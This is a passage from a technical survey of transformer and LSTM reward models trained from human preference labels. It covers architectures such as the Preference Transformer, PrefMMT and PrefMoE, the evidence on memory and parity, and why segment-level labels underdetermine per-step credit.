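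Discarding the weights also discards any history encoded in them. In the Key task, PT could raise r̂_t for a treasure step that follows a key visit, or leave r̂_t unchanged and raise only the step's weight. Both could rank segments correctly, but only the first would give the agent an incentive to fetch the key. Kim and colleagues used PT to teach a double backflip, which a Markovian reward could not teach. This is evidence that r̂_t does depend on history, at least in that task.

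A smaller mismatch between reward learning and policy training is the amount of history the model uses. In a 100-step training segment, the model computes the first reward from one step, the fiftieth from 50, and only the last from all 100. During policy training, it computes every reward after the first 99 steps of an episode from a full 100-step window.

Before training the policy, Kim and colleagues divide the learned rewards by the difference in return between the best and worst trajectories in the dataset, then multiply them by the maximum episode length. They do this to stabilise implicit Q-learning. The division also cancels the factor of H between an average and a sum, because scaling every reward by a constant scales the difference in returns by the same constant.

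### A small network

The standard PT has one causal layer with four attention heads, followed by the single-head preference attention layer. Both layers have a width of 256. With segments of 100 steps, the causal layer processes 200 tokens at a time. Kim and colleagues trained it for 10,000 gradient steps in batches of 256. On one graphics card, learning a reward for AntMaze from 1,000 labels took less than ten minutes, and training a policy with that reward took about an hour.

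They kept the network small for speed and note that more layers and longer training can improve its performance. For the double backflip, they used three causal layers with eight heads, and the agent gathered its own data instead of learning from a stored dataset. The agent first explored for 10,000 steps. The judges then labelled 100 pairs in each of three rounds, 10,000 steps apart. After each round, the updated PT assigned new rewards to all the stored experience.

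### Later designs without a weight layer

Several later models keep PT's causal transformer but drop the layer that produces importance weights. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) replaces that layer with two small networks. It reuses preference labels from one robot task in another by matching similar segments, and about a quarter of the transferred labels were wrong. Its Robust Preference Transformer splits each x_t into two halves, using one to produce the mean of a bell-shaped distribution for the step's reward and the other to produce the variance. The loss adds the cross-entropy for the means to the average cross-entropy over five random draws from the distributions. Shrinking every variance to zero would make the random draws redundant, so an extra term penalises distributions that become too narrow.

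PrefMMT separates states from actions. Zhao and colleagues argue that people judge how an action fits a situation, such as whether the angle of a gripper suits the orientation of an object, and that a model should treat the two kinds of input as distinct. Their network has three parts:

- Two separate encoders, each a three-layer causal transformer, process the sequence of states and the sequence of actions.
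- A joint encoder applies causal cross-attention, in which queries from the state sequence score the actions so far, and queries from the action sequence score the states so far.
- A pooling step averages the two results into one reward per step.

PrefMMT scores a segment by adding these rewards, each with a weight of 1. Zhao and colleagues write that the score "is not a simple equal sum", because the attention inside the encoders has already weighted each reward. But this attention only affects the size of each r̂_t, and the causal masks prevent later steps from changing how much an earlier one counts. PrefMMT therefore scores segments as the LSTM baseline does, with history-dependent rewards and equal weights. One advantage over PT is that the labels train the same quantity that the agent collects, apart from discounting and the length of the window.

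PrefMMT's separation of states and actions is also a smaller change from PT than the name "multimodal transformer" suggests. PT already gives each state and each action its own token, and its causal layer lets an action attend to any earlier state. PrefMMT builds these connections into the architecture, whereas PT has to learn them. PrefMMT also uses three layers in each of its first encoders, while the standard PT uses one. Zhao and colleagues tested one version without the joint encoder and another without the separate encoders, but neither adds PT's weight layer, so these tests cannot show whether the importance weights would have helped.

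### Several experts for labels that conflict

Large sets of preference labels often come from many people with different standards. One judge may favour a steady gait and another may favour speed, so a single reward model has to compromise. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a mixture of experts, a set of parallel networks whose outputs the model blends in varying proportions. All the experts share PrefMMT's separate encoders for states and actions, but four copies replace its joint encoder. Each copy has its own cross-attention weights and produces its own reward for every step.

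A small network, the router, decides how to blend them. It averages the encoded states and actions over the whole segment and computes four shares g that add up to 1. The reward for step t is

$$\hat r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k\, \hat r_t^{\,k}$$

where r̂_t^k is the reward from expert k. The segment score is the sum of these rewards, or equally the blend of the four experts' own segment scores. If only two experts have a share in a segment and they score it 3 and −1, shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give 2.2, while the reverse shares give −0.2. With a single expert the model is identical to PrefMMT.

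Without precautions, the router tends to send everything to one expert. Yuan and colleagues report that this happened within 1,000 rounds of training. They therefore add a penalty equal to 0.01 times the sum of the squared differences between each expert's average share in a batch and one quarter. If one expert takes everything, the sum is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.0075, which is small next to the loss of 0.69 for a coin-flip prediction. Because the penalty applies to averages over a batch, the router can still send a single segment to one expert without increasing the penalty much.

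Like PT's importance weights, the shares depend on the whole segment, including what comes after step t. However, they are the same for every step, so they affect how the segment is judged rather than which steps get more weight. PrefMoE also continues to use shares after training. The router computes new ones for each window of recent steps, and the agent receives the blended reward.

PrefMoE can represent disagreement between judges only to a limited extent, because its router receives the segment but not the identity of the person who judged it. If 60 out of 100 people prefer segment A and 40 prefer segment B, the best prediction is a 0.6 probability that A is preferred, and PrefMoE can do no better on this pair than a single well-trained network. Its experts can score different kinds of behaviour by different standards. That may prevent conflicting labels about one kind of segment from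 distorting the rewards for the rest, but it does not give each judge a separate reward.

### Other ways to use attention

PT learns its importance weights from preference labels, then discards the weights. Several related models get step weights from another source or keep them for the agent. Gao and colleagues compute theirs by applying a softmax to −d_t/τ, where d_t is the distance between a step and the nearest step in an expert demonstration. A low temperature τ concentrates the weight on the step closest to the expert, and a high one spreads it evenly. These weights stay fixed while the reward model learns, so preference labels cannot shift credit between steps by changing the weights.

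*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) uses a transformer that predicts the next state of the environment. It treats the attention each step receives in this prediction as a measure of the step's importance, and uses that measure when updating the reward model. However, a step that helps predict the next state may not matter to the person judging the behaviour.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses attention weights when training a language model's policy. Its reward model gives a single reward at the end of a text, and the attention weights determine how much of that reward each token receives. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) does something similar for control, with a transformer that learns to predict the return of whole episodes. Its step rewards come from the attention calculation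 and guide the agent's learning. They need not add up to the episode's return, and unlike PT's rewards, they have no fixed relation to the value given in the training data.

Other transformer methods do not compare the scores of two segments. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, split the labelled pairs into a set of preferred segments and a set of rejected ones, and put both segments of a tied pair into both sets. One transformer encodes each segment as a vector, and a second combines the vectors of many segments into a summary. Training pulls summaries of preferred segments together and pushes them away from summaries of rejected ones. The reward at step t is the cosine similarity between the encoded trajectory so far and the summary of all preferred segments. Because the encoder averages over time, an early mistake can lower the reward of many later steps.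 The method also discards the pairing between segments, so a mediocre segment that was chosen over a terrible one counts as preferred behaviour.

*Robometer* keeps pairwise labels but predicts them directly, without first computing a score for each video. It builds on a vision-language model with about four billion parameters and takes eight frames from each of the two videos in a pair. The model inserts a progress token after every frame of the first video and one preference token at the end of the whole sequence. A small classifier turns the preference token's vector into a probability. Because the videos have no separate scores, the model could predict that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which the Bradley-Terry rule makes impossible. Causal masking limits each progress token to the frames before it, much as in PT's first stage. The agent's reward comes from these progress tokens,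 so the preference labels can influence it only through the network that both kinds of token share.

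## Long segments: remembering an event and keeping track of a changing state

Both the LSTM baseline and the Preference Transformer can let a reward depend on steps far back in a segment. Whether one of them "handles long segments" better is hard to answer as it stands, because the phrase covers three different abilities:

- **Recall:** one distant event affects the current reward, as the key does in the Key task, and the steps in between do not matter.
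- **State tracking:** many steps each change a hidden quantity, and the reward depends on its current value.
- **Length extrapolation:** the model runs on sequences longer than any it saw in training.

A network can be good at remembering an event but poor at keeping track of a changing state, or vice versa. Most of the evidence comes from agents with memory or from networks that classify strings of symbols, so it applies to reward models only indirectly.

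### Recalling one distant event

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, define how far back a task reaches. The reward memory length is the smallest n for which the last n steps predict the current reward as well as the full history does:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid o_{t-n+1:t}, a_{t-n+1:t}]$$

Here o stands for observations and a for actions, and the equation must hold at every step of every possible history. A Markovian reward has a memory length of at most 1. In the Key task, the memory length is nearly the whole 100-step episode, because an agent may pick up the key early and wander before reaching the treasure.

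An LSTM must carry its memory of a key pickup through every later update. To preserve half of that memory, its forget gate must average about 0.993 over 100 steps and 0.9995 over 1,500 steps. Attention can access the pickup directly, however many steps ago it happened.

Distance still affects attention at the start of training, when the weights are close to uniform. A 100-step segment enters PT as 200 tokens, so the token for the key pickup begins with a weight of about 0.005 at the last step. An LSTM with its forget gate at 0.95 passes on about 0.006 of the signal over the same distance. These figures are rough because other weights also scale both signals, but they suggest that the two networks can start with signals of similar strength at 100 steps. At 1,000 steps, the attention weight would start at 0.0005, while the LSTM would pass on less than 10⁻²² with the same gate, because its signal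 shrinks exponentially with length rather than in inverse proportion to it.

Ni and colleagues tested recall in agents, not reward models. In their Passive T-Maze, the agent sees at the first step which of two goals is correct, then walks down a corridor and must turn towards that goal at the end. Small penalties for falling behind keep it moving, so remembering the goal is the only hard part. An agent with perfect memory earns 1.0, and the best agent without memory earns 0.5 on average by guessing. They compared LSTM and transformer agents with hidden vectors of the same size, gave them a context as long as the episode, and averaged the results of ten runs. The transformer solved the task at every length tested from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM began to fail at 250 steps, where it earned less than 0.5.

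The transformer's lead was much smaller in a visual version of the task, where the agent saw a colour, collected apples for a while, and then had to choose the door of the same colour. Beyond 120 steps the transformer did slightly better than the LSTM, but both succeeded only about a third of the time, which an agent can do without memory. Most of the reward came from the apples, so the training signal for remembering the colour was weak. Preference labels could cause a similar problem if a distant event decides only a few of the judge's choices.

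The same experiments separate memory from credit assignment, which is working out which earlier action led to a later reward. Ni and colleagues measure credit assignment by the number of steps before the best action starts to yield more reward than the alternatives. In the Passive T-Maze this number is 1, because a wrong step is penalized immediately. In their Active T-Maze, the information about the goal is one step to the left of the start, so the agent has to begin with a step that brings no benefit until the end of the corridor. Transformers did better than LSTMs at lengths of around 100, but both failed at 250, even though the transformer could remember a goal for 1,500 steps.

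This failure concerns the policy that learns from the rewards, because a reward model does not choose actions. In the Key task, an accurate reward model gives no reward for picking up the key, so the policy has to learn that the detour is worthwhile, whichever network computed the reward.

If the T-Maze results applied directly to reward models, recall would give PT little advantage on 100-step segments, since the LSTM agents started to fail only at 250. The threshold may differ for reward models because the agents trained for up to 10 million steps, while a preference dataset may contain only a few hundred labels. Ni and colleagues also found that transformers learned more slowly than LSTMs on most of the simulated robots they tried. Those tasks hid either the robot's positions or its velocities, and an agent can estimate the hidden values from a few recent steps.

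### A switch that every press reverses

Early and colleagues built a small dataset called Push Switch that requires state tracking. Each step has a value v and may include a press of a switch, which flips it between on and off. The reward for a step is v while the switch is on and zero while it is off. The input includes the presses but not the switch's position, which depends on whether the number of presses so far is odd or even (its parity).

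| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value v | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Press | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | |
| Reward | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Reward without the first press | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Removing the first press changes the reward at every step. The Key task is less sensitive to removing a single event, because an agent that visits the key zone twice could skip one visit and still have the key.

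A recurrent network needs only one bit of memory for this. Suppose an LSTM cell holds 1 when the switch is on and −1 when it is off. As in the Key task, the gates leave the cell unchanged until a press and then replace its value with the candidate. If the candidate depends on the current hidden state through a large negative weight, it is close to −1 when the switch was on and close to 1 when it was off. Each press therefore resets the cell to a value near 1 or −1, so small errors don't build up and the same rule works however long the segment is.

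Training did not reliably find such a solution. Early and colleagues generated 5,000 sequences of 10 to 20 steps and labelled each with its total payoff. The LSTM that predicts a reward at every step, without the skip connection, had a mean squared error of 0.262 for totals and 0.021 for single rewards. The LSTM that predicts only from its final state had errors of 0.663 and 0.206. The 0.262 is an average over ten runs with a standard error of 0.154, so the runs must have differed widely. The Markovian network failed on Push Switch but worked on a companion dataset in which the input includes the switch's position. Many robotics tasks resemble the companion dataset, since a simulator can include the angle of a lid or the position of a switch in the state.

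### Why attention has trouble with parity

Attention can easily detect whether something has happened at least once. A treasure step only needs to attend to one key-zone step. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, gives a similar example for bit strings, where a transformer can check that a string is all ones by attending to any zero it contains. Attending to a single press can't determine whether the number of presses is odd or even, because each press reverses the answer.

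The simplest way for attention to combine the presses is to average them. If every step has the same weight, 50 presses in 100 steps average 0.50 and 51 presses average 0.51, yet the correct outputs are opposite. Over 1,000 steps, one press changes the average by only 0.001.

Hahn proved a general version of this. In a transformer with softmax attention and fixed parameters, changing any one symbol except the last shifts the final output vector by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the length of the input. As n grows, predictions that depend on parity approach chance. A recurrent network has no such limit, because one changed bit can reverse its final state however long the input is. Hahn also considered hard attention, in which each position looks only at its best match. Fixing a fraction of the symbols can then capture so much of the attention that most of the remaining symbols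 no longer affect the output.

These theorems concern inputs whose length grows without limit. Hahn notes that a transformer can be built to make no mistakes up to any given maximum length, although it needs more layers, more heads or larger weights as that maximum grows. The result is therefore much less restrictive when segments are limited to 100 steps.

A model can compute parity at a fixed length by combining attention with a feed-forward network that Rumelhart and colleagues described in 1986. If k of the first t steps contain a press, attention supplies k/t, and the position embedding can supply 1/t. The first hidden unit then outputs 1 if k is at least 1, the second if k is at least 2, and so on up to 100. Adding the outputs of the odd-numbered units and subtracting those of the even-numbered ones gives 1 if k is odd and 0 if k is even. A causal layer like PT's could in principle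 use this method to compute the switch's position over 100 steps.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, went further and constructed a two-layer transformer that computes parity at any length:

1. The first attention layer averages the input to get k/n, the share of ones.
2. A feed-forward network marks the position whose number equals k.
3. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even positions. The sign of the difference between them shows whether the marked position is odd or even.

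They ran it on strings of up to 1,000 bits without an error. The margin is tiny, however. For even n, the output before the final logistic function is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\, \frac{2 \tanh c}{n^2}$$

where c is a constant that the designer chooses. With c = 1 and n = 100, an odd number of ones gives a probability of 0.50004. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can make the margin as large as desired.

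Chiang and Cholak could not train a transformer to learn parity, even with the same number of layers and heads as their construction. When they varied the one parameter that computes k/n, the error rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would have difficulty finding the correct value.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation. It defines a function's sensitivity as the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For n input bits, parity has sensitivity n, the sensitivity of a majority vote grows like √n, and a function that returns the first bit has sensitivity 1. Hahn and Rofin prove that when a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, a tiny random change to its parameters usually produces a very different and less sensitive function. Parameters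 that compute highly sensitive functions exist, but gradient descent is unlikely to reach them. In earlier experiments that they cite, recurrent networks learned parity easily and still computed it correctly on strings longer than those in training.

Hahn and Rofin add that the brittleness disappears if the transformer has a scratchpad, where it writes intermediate results and reads them back. PT has no scratchpad. With one, it could record the switch's position after every step in Push Switch, much as a recurrent network does with its hidden state.

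None of this work tested a reward model. Early and colleagues did not try a transformer on Push Switch, and Kim and colleagues did not include a parity task. People's preferences about a robot probably seldom depend on the parity of dozens of events. A count of two or three is more realistic. Kim and colleagues report that PT handled counts of this size, with the double backflip and a triple one.

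### Replacing outdated information

A new event often cancels an older one. If a robot receives a second instruction, the first no longer matters, so its memory has to replace the old content but doesn't need to count anything. In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this with the Endless T-Maze, a series of corridors that each begin with a new cue for the next turn. The table gives success rates for corridors of random length up to 10 steps, averaged over ten training runs.

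| Corridors | LSTM | Gated transformer | Decaying memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decaying memory, called Fast and Forgetful Memory, stores the past as traces that fade exponentially. It did well when all corridors had the same length, with a success rate of 1.00 in most settings, but failed when lengths varied, while the LSTM worked in both cases.

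The transformer's failure is weak evidence about whether it can overwrite what it remembers, because it did barely better than chance even with a single corridor, where it only had to remember one cue for a few steps. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that sparse rewards made its training unstable. On an easy grid task with regular rewards, the same transformer succeeded in every episode, while the LSTM succeeded in only 52%. Ni and colleagues' transformer had solved a very similar maze with a corridor 150 times as long. They used a different learning algorithm and a different version of the transformer, so these details can evidently matter more than the choice between recurrence and attention. A reward model learns directly from labels and does not have to find rare rewards by exploring, so the suspected cause of this failure does not apply to it.

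The comparison among recurrent networks is cleaner because Shchendrigin and colleagues trained the same agent with an LSTM, a GRU and a plain recurrent network without gates. The plain network succeeded in only a few settings. The GRU handled changes in the number of corridors well but changes in their length less well. The LSTM was the best at both, which they credit to its separate forget gate. Every agent, including the LSTM, scored zero on a harder task in which three coloured cubes jump to new places and the agent has to remember where each one is.

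*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) increased the demand on memory in small steps while keeping the rest of the task the same. In one family of tasks, each observation is the fractional part of the sum of the previous k observations. With k = 2, for example, 0.7 and 0.6 lead to 0.3. The agent earns a reward for choosing the interval that contains the next observation. The task resembles parity, but with continuous values, since every one of the last k observations affects the answer. Results got worse as k rose, under both learning algorithms and for all the memory networks tested. A plain recurrent network did as well as an LSTM or slightly better on these sums, but the LSTM did clearly better when the rule added squares.

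Wang and colleagues also delayed the reward in tasks where the agent does not need memory to act well. In these tasks, networks with memory did no better than a network without it. Memory helps only when the task requires it, and it can make learning harder in other tasks because the model must learn to ignore irrelevant steps.

### The cost of longer segments

The computation a recurrent network needs grows in proportion to the segment length H, while the computation for attention grows with H², because attention compares every token with every other. In PT, a 100-step segment produces 40,000 pairs of tokens, about half of which the causal mask discards, and a 200-step segment produces 160,000.

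At 100 steps, or 200 tokens, the quadratic part of attention is still the smaller part of the computation. With vectors of 256 numbers, the four weight matrices of an attention layer require about 262,000 multiplications per token, while comparing one token with 200 others and averaging their value vectors requires about 102,000. The two numbers of multiplications become equal at 512 tokens, or 256 steps. A transformer can also process all the steps of a training segment at once on a graphics card, while an LSTM has to process them in order.

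The gap is wider when the trained model assigns rewards to a stored dataset, because PT processes a separate window for each step. For an episode of 1,000 steps, PT's windows contain about 95,000 steps in total, whereas an LSTM needs 1,000 updates. PT cannot simply reuse its results from the previous window, because each step has moved back one place and has a different position embedding.

### Running beyond the training length

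Learned position embeddings exist only up to a maximum position, as Chiang and Cholak point out. A PT trained only on 100-step segments therefore has no trained vector for position 101. Embeddings computed from a formula are available at any position, but they do not guarantee good results on longer inputs.

Chiang and Cholak showed this with a pure recall task, in which a transformer has to report the first symbol of a string. Training on strings of length 10 gave accuracy hardly better than chance on strings of length 1,000. Even training on length 300 did not give perfect accuracy. The reason is dilution. If the attention score of the right position exceeds all the others by c, its weight among n positions is

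$$\frac{e^c}{e^c + n - 1}$$

With c = 5, the weight is 0.60 at n = 100 but only 0.13 at n = 1,000. Multiplying all attention scores by log n solved the problem for every training length tested.

PT avoids dilution because it never receives more than 100 steps, but it therefore has no access to anything older. In a version of the Key task with longer episodes, an agent might collect the key at step 50 and reach the treasure at step 200, when PT's window covers steps 101 to 200. If another agent missed the key but moved in exactly the same way from step 101 onward, the two windows would be identical, and PT would give both agents the same reward. More labels or layers cannot change this while the window stays at 100 steps.

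A recurrent model that runs from the start of the episode, as Early and colleagues' model does, can still have the key in its hidden state at step 200. If it restarted on each 100-step window, it would lose the key too. But running from the start takes 200 consecutive updates, and training on 100-step segments never involved more than 100. Suppose the forget gate has settled at 0.995. During training, a stored key never faded below 61% of its original strength. After 150 steps it is at 47%, and after 500 it is at 8%. The labels did not determine how the output network should treat either value. The reward will probably be right at 47%, because the cell is still closer to the values that represented the key in training than to zero, and will probably be wrong at 8%.

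How well a recurrent model extrapolates therefore depends on what it stores. The cell in Push Switch should do well because each press restores it to full strength. A running count, such as the elapsed time in the Timer task, may do worse because it eventually reaches values that never occurred in training. Shchendrigin and colleagues trained LSTM agents on corridors of random length up to 5, and these agents had partial success at length 10.

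The labels also limit what the networks can learn. A judge who watches 100 steps cannot see a key pickup 150 steps before the treasure, so no label directly trains the network on that case. If the video shows the agent holding the key, the judge may still reward the treasure steps, but neither network's input then contains the information that explains the choice. Early and colleagues avoided this problem by training on whole episodes of up to 500 steps, with exact returns as labels. A human judge would need 15 seconds to watch a 500-step segment at the speed of Kim and colleagues' videos, five times as long as their clips.

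Attention does not require the 100-step limit, which comes from the way PT runs. The gated transformer that Shchendrigin and colleagues tested stores internal results from earlier stretches, which gives it some access to events before the current window. *Learning to Focus* (De Dios Allegue, He and Oliehoek, 2025) tested another approach, letting a transformer that predicts the next state and reward in Atari games learn how far to look back. In one version, each attention head learned a strict cut-off. In another, each head learned a preferred distance, and its attention faded smoothly on either side. The smooth version raised the average score from 0.13 to 0.23, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, and beat the original model in 19 of 26 games. The strict cut-offs often removed useful steps and brought no consistent gain. This model is closer to a reward model than the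 maze agents are, because it predicts rewards from history, but it learns from the game's true rewards. Its heads also started with a reach of only about six steps.

Kim and colleagues used 100-step segments in all their experiments, so their results cannot show how the gap between the LSTM baseline and PT changes with segment length. Some of their tasks may also need little memory. Ni and colleagues point out that tasks in MuJoCo, the simulator behind Hopper and Walker2d, need very little because the state contains almost everything relevant and most rewards are immediate. This applies to the benchmarks' own rewards, but human judges can take more history into account. In AntMaze, for example, judges were instructed to count wandering against a robot, and wandering cannot be seen in any single state.

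## How far labels on whole segments fix the credit of single steps

A preference label constrains the scores of two segments, but the policy learns from the rewards of single steps. Many different sets of step rewards give the same segment scores, so a reward model can predict every label correctly and still lead the agent to learn the wrong behaviour. The same problem exists throughout multiple instance learning. Jang and Kwon, in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, note that theorists had mostly studied when an algorithm can learn to label whole bags, and had neglected when it can learn to label the items inside them.

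In the most favourable case, judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and label every possible pair many times. Their labels then give the exact preference probability for each pair, which fixes every segment score up to a shared constant. More labels would not resolve any ambiguity that remains.

### Equal weights let reward move between steps

The LSTM baseline adds up its step rewards. Let φ_t be any function of the first t steps of a segment that is zero at the start and at the end, so φ_0 = φ_H = 0. Now change every reward to

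$$r'_t = r_t + \varphi_t - \varphi_{t-1}$$

In the sum, each φ_t appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the segment score stays the same:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} r'_t = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t + \varphi_H - \varphi_0 = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t$$

One can think of φ_t as the reward that the model has paid out in advance by step t and must take back before the segment ends. With φ_1 = 3 and φ_2 = −2, a three-step segment changes as follows:

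| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Change | +3 | −5 | +2 | 0 |
| New reward | 4 | −3 | 1 | 2 |

The best step is now ranked worst, and labels on whole segments cannot reveal the error. Step rewards in Early and colleagues' final-state LSTM were just as unconstrained, which is why the model could predict returns well but step rewards badly.

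A Markovian reward has far less of this freedom. Suppose two Markovian rewards differ by d(s, a) and give all H-step segments the same scores, up to a constant. The segment from step 1 to step H and the segment from step 2 to step H + 1 share all but one step each, so d must be equal at steps 1 and H + 1. If the agent can get from any state and action to any other in exactly H steps, d is the same everywhere, so the two rewards differ only by a constant. This argument does not apply to a history-dependent model, because its history restarts with each segment. The model can reward the same moment differently when it is the fiftieth step of one segment and the forty-ninth of another.

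Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved related results for Markovian rewards and unlimited data. Comparisons of whole trajectories don't rule out changes to the reward much like φ, but comparisons of fragments of every length, down to single steps, do. They left the case of restricted lengths to future work. Varying the length should help a history-dependent model too, since φ would have to be the same for all segments at every length the judges compare. Kim and colleagues used only segments of 100 steps.

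The proofs also depend on noise in the judge's choices. If a judge picks the better segment 73% of the time, that rate shows how far apart the two segments are. The scripted teacher that Kim and colleagues used always picks the better segment, so its labels show only which one is better, and even unlimited labels from it would fix less than this favourable case assumes.

### When the freedom does no harm

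φ does not always change which policies are best. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) restates a 1999 result that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Here γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that this is because the differences add up to a total that depends only on a trajectory's length and its two end points. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the result to functions of the history, such as φ.

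This protection is weaker in reward learning because the labels fix undiscounted sums. The change to each reward is therefore φ_t − φ_{t−1} rather than γφ_t − φ_{t−1}, which leaves the agent an extra reward of (1 − γ)φ_t at each step. With γ = 0.99, holding φ at 1 for 99 steps adds about 0.63 in discounted reward.

Computing rewards over a sliding window can do much more damage, because the agent receives only the last reward in each window. Suppose that a recurrent model runs on windows of two steps, and that φ_1 is 1 if the robot is upright in the first step and 0 if it has fallen. When the robot is upright in the first step, the model makes that step's reward 1 too high and the second step's reward 1 too low. The agent receives only the second reward, so it loses 1 after every upright step. The labels are the same as before, but the agent now has a reason to fall over. A model that runs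 through a whole labelled episode, as Early and colleagues' LSTM does, avoids this problem because the agent receives the reward for every step.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, narrow the freedom with an additional equation. They train a GRU to score any stretch of an episode, and require the scores of the two parts to add up to the episode's return wherever it is cut. A step's reward is the change in score when that step is added to the stretch before it, and a second network learns the average of these changes for each state and action. Score can now be moved from the part before a cut to the part after it only if all pasts that could lead to the same future change by the same amount. So φ can depend on the state at the cut but not on how the agent got there.

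This equation holds only if the return is a sum of Markovian rewards. In the Key task, no scores for the two parts can satisfy it, because the second half is worth more when the first half includes the key.

### Learned weights leave more open

The Preference Transformer averages its rewards with weights of its own choosing. Take any segment with a required score S, and any rewards for its steps such that the smallest is below S and the largest above it. Some set of positive weights that sum to 1 then gives exactly S. To find one, let m be the plain average of the rewards and suppose that S is above m. Give each step a weight of (1 − λ)/H and add λ to the weight of the step with the highest reward, r_max. The score is

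$$(1-\lambda)\, m + \lambda\, r_{\max}, \qquad \text{which equals } S \text{ when } \lambda = \frac{S - m}{r_{\max} - m}$$

This λ lies between 0 and 1. If S is below m, the same method works with the lowest reward.

Two steps are enough to show what this means for the policy. All four of these combinations score 1:

| Rewards for steps 1 and 2 | Weights |
|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | any |
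| 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| −8 and 2 | 0.1 and 0.9 |

The policy receives the rewards without the weights, so depending on the row, it gets a higher reward for the second step, equal rewards for both steps, or a higher reward for the first.

With equal weights, two solutions must at least agree on the total reward of each segment, but when the model can choose the weights, the rewards only have to lie on both sides of the score. As an extreme example, if all scores lie between −1 and 1, PT could give −2 to each of the first 99 steps and 2 to the last. A weight of 0.25 on the last step would then give a score of −1, 0.5 would give 0, and 0.75 would give 1. PT could predict every label by changing only that weight. But the agent receives only the last reward of each window, so it would get 2 at every step and learn nothing.

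PT has the components it would need for this, because its position embeddings mark the last step and it computes that step's key vector from the whole segment.

Both arguments concern unrestricted functions, but a real network has a limited form, and its regularisation and training select one of the many solutions that fit. An LSTM receives no step number, so to use φ freely it would have to track the step count in its hidden state and cancel all advances by step 100. PT receives the step number directly, so it can more easily learn solutions that depend on position. However, its attention starts out close to uniform, and while it stays that way, a label pushes all the rewards in a segment about equally, as in the LSTM baseline. Kim and colleagues also trained PT with 10% dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) and a small penalty on large parameters, which both discourage extreme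 solutions. These constraints don't guarantee that the learned rewards match what the judge valued.

### What this means for attention as credit assignment

Kim and colleagues write that the importance weights let their model assign credit within a segment. The weights do divide the segment's score among its steps. This does not guarantee that the agent receives the right credit, because the agent does not receive the weights and the segment labels do not determine the reward for each step.

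The evidence for PT on single steps consists of reward and weight curves for two AntMaze segments, and some videos. In the successful segment, the reward rises as the robot approaches the goal. In the failed one, it stays low while the robot struggles in a corner and then flips over. The weights peak at a decisive turn and at the flip. Whether such peaks explain a judge's choice is a separate question. The curves and PT's good results on AntMaze suggest that training found a sensible solution there, though the weights alone would not have ensured it.

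Training did less well on another task, box-close, in which a robot arm puts a lid on a box. Gao and colleagues plotted the learned rewards for one segment against the benchmark's own reward. The Markovian model's curve was almost flat, while PT's varied more but was still far from the true reward. The flat curve is more likely due to the use of only 100 or 200 labels than to the Bradley-Terry loss, which Gao and colleagues blame, since plentiful labels would leave a Markovian reward little freedom. They say the loss stops separating two segments once the better one has the higher score, but its slope only shrinks, from 0.5 when the scores are equal to 0.27 at a difference of 1.

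*PRIMT* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reward models that learn from the judgements of large pretrained models. A baseline could capture preferences between trajectories but gave noisy rewards to single steps. Adding synthetic variations of trajectories and an auxiliary causal loss brought the step rewards closer to the true ones. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which concerns rewards for steps in a language model's reasoning, warns that learned attention weights over items in a bag can lead to degenerate solutions because nothing constrains the weights directly.

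### Weights from an expert demonstration

If segment labels don't determine how much credit each step gets, adding another kind of data may help determine it. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out a reward function that the other allows. But they add that most kinds of data are ambiguous in similar ways.

Gao and colleagues' search-based weighting gives the most weight to the steps closest to expert behaviour. It takes its additional information from a single demonstration. These weights are fixed in advance, so the model cannot adjust them to offset changes in the rewards, as PT can.

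Across eight MetaWorld tasks with 200 labels, the average success rate was 68.7%, compared with 42.5% for the same Markovian model with equal weights. Neither source of information explains the gain alone. On box-close with 100 labels, success rates were:

- 1.6% with the labels alone
- 17.6% when the agent simply imitated the demonstration
- 0.4% when the reward was closeness to the demonstration
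- 46.8% with search-based weighting

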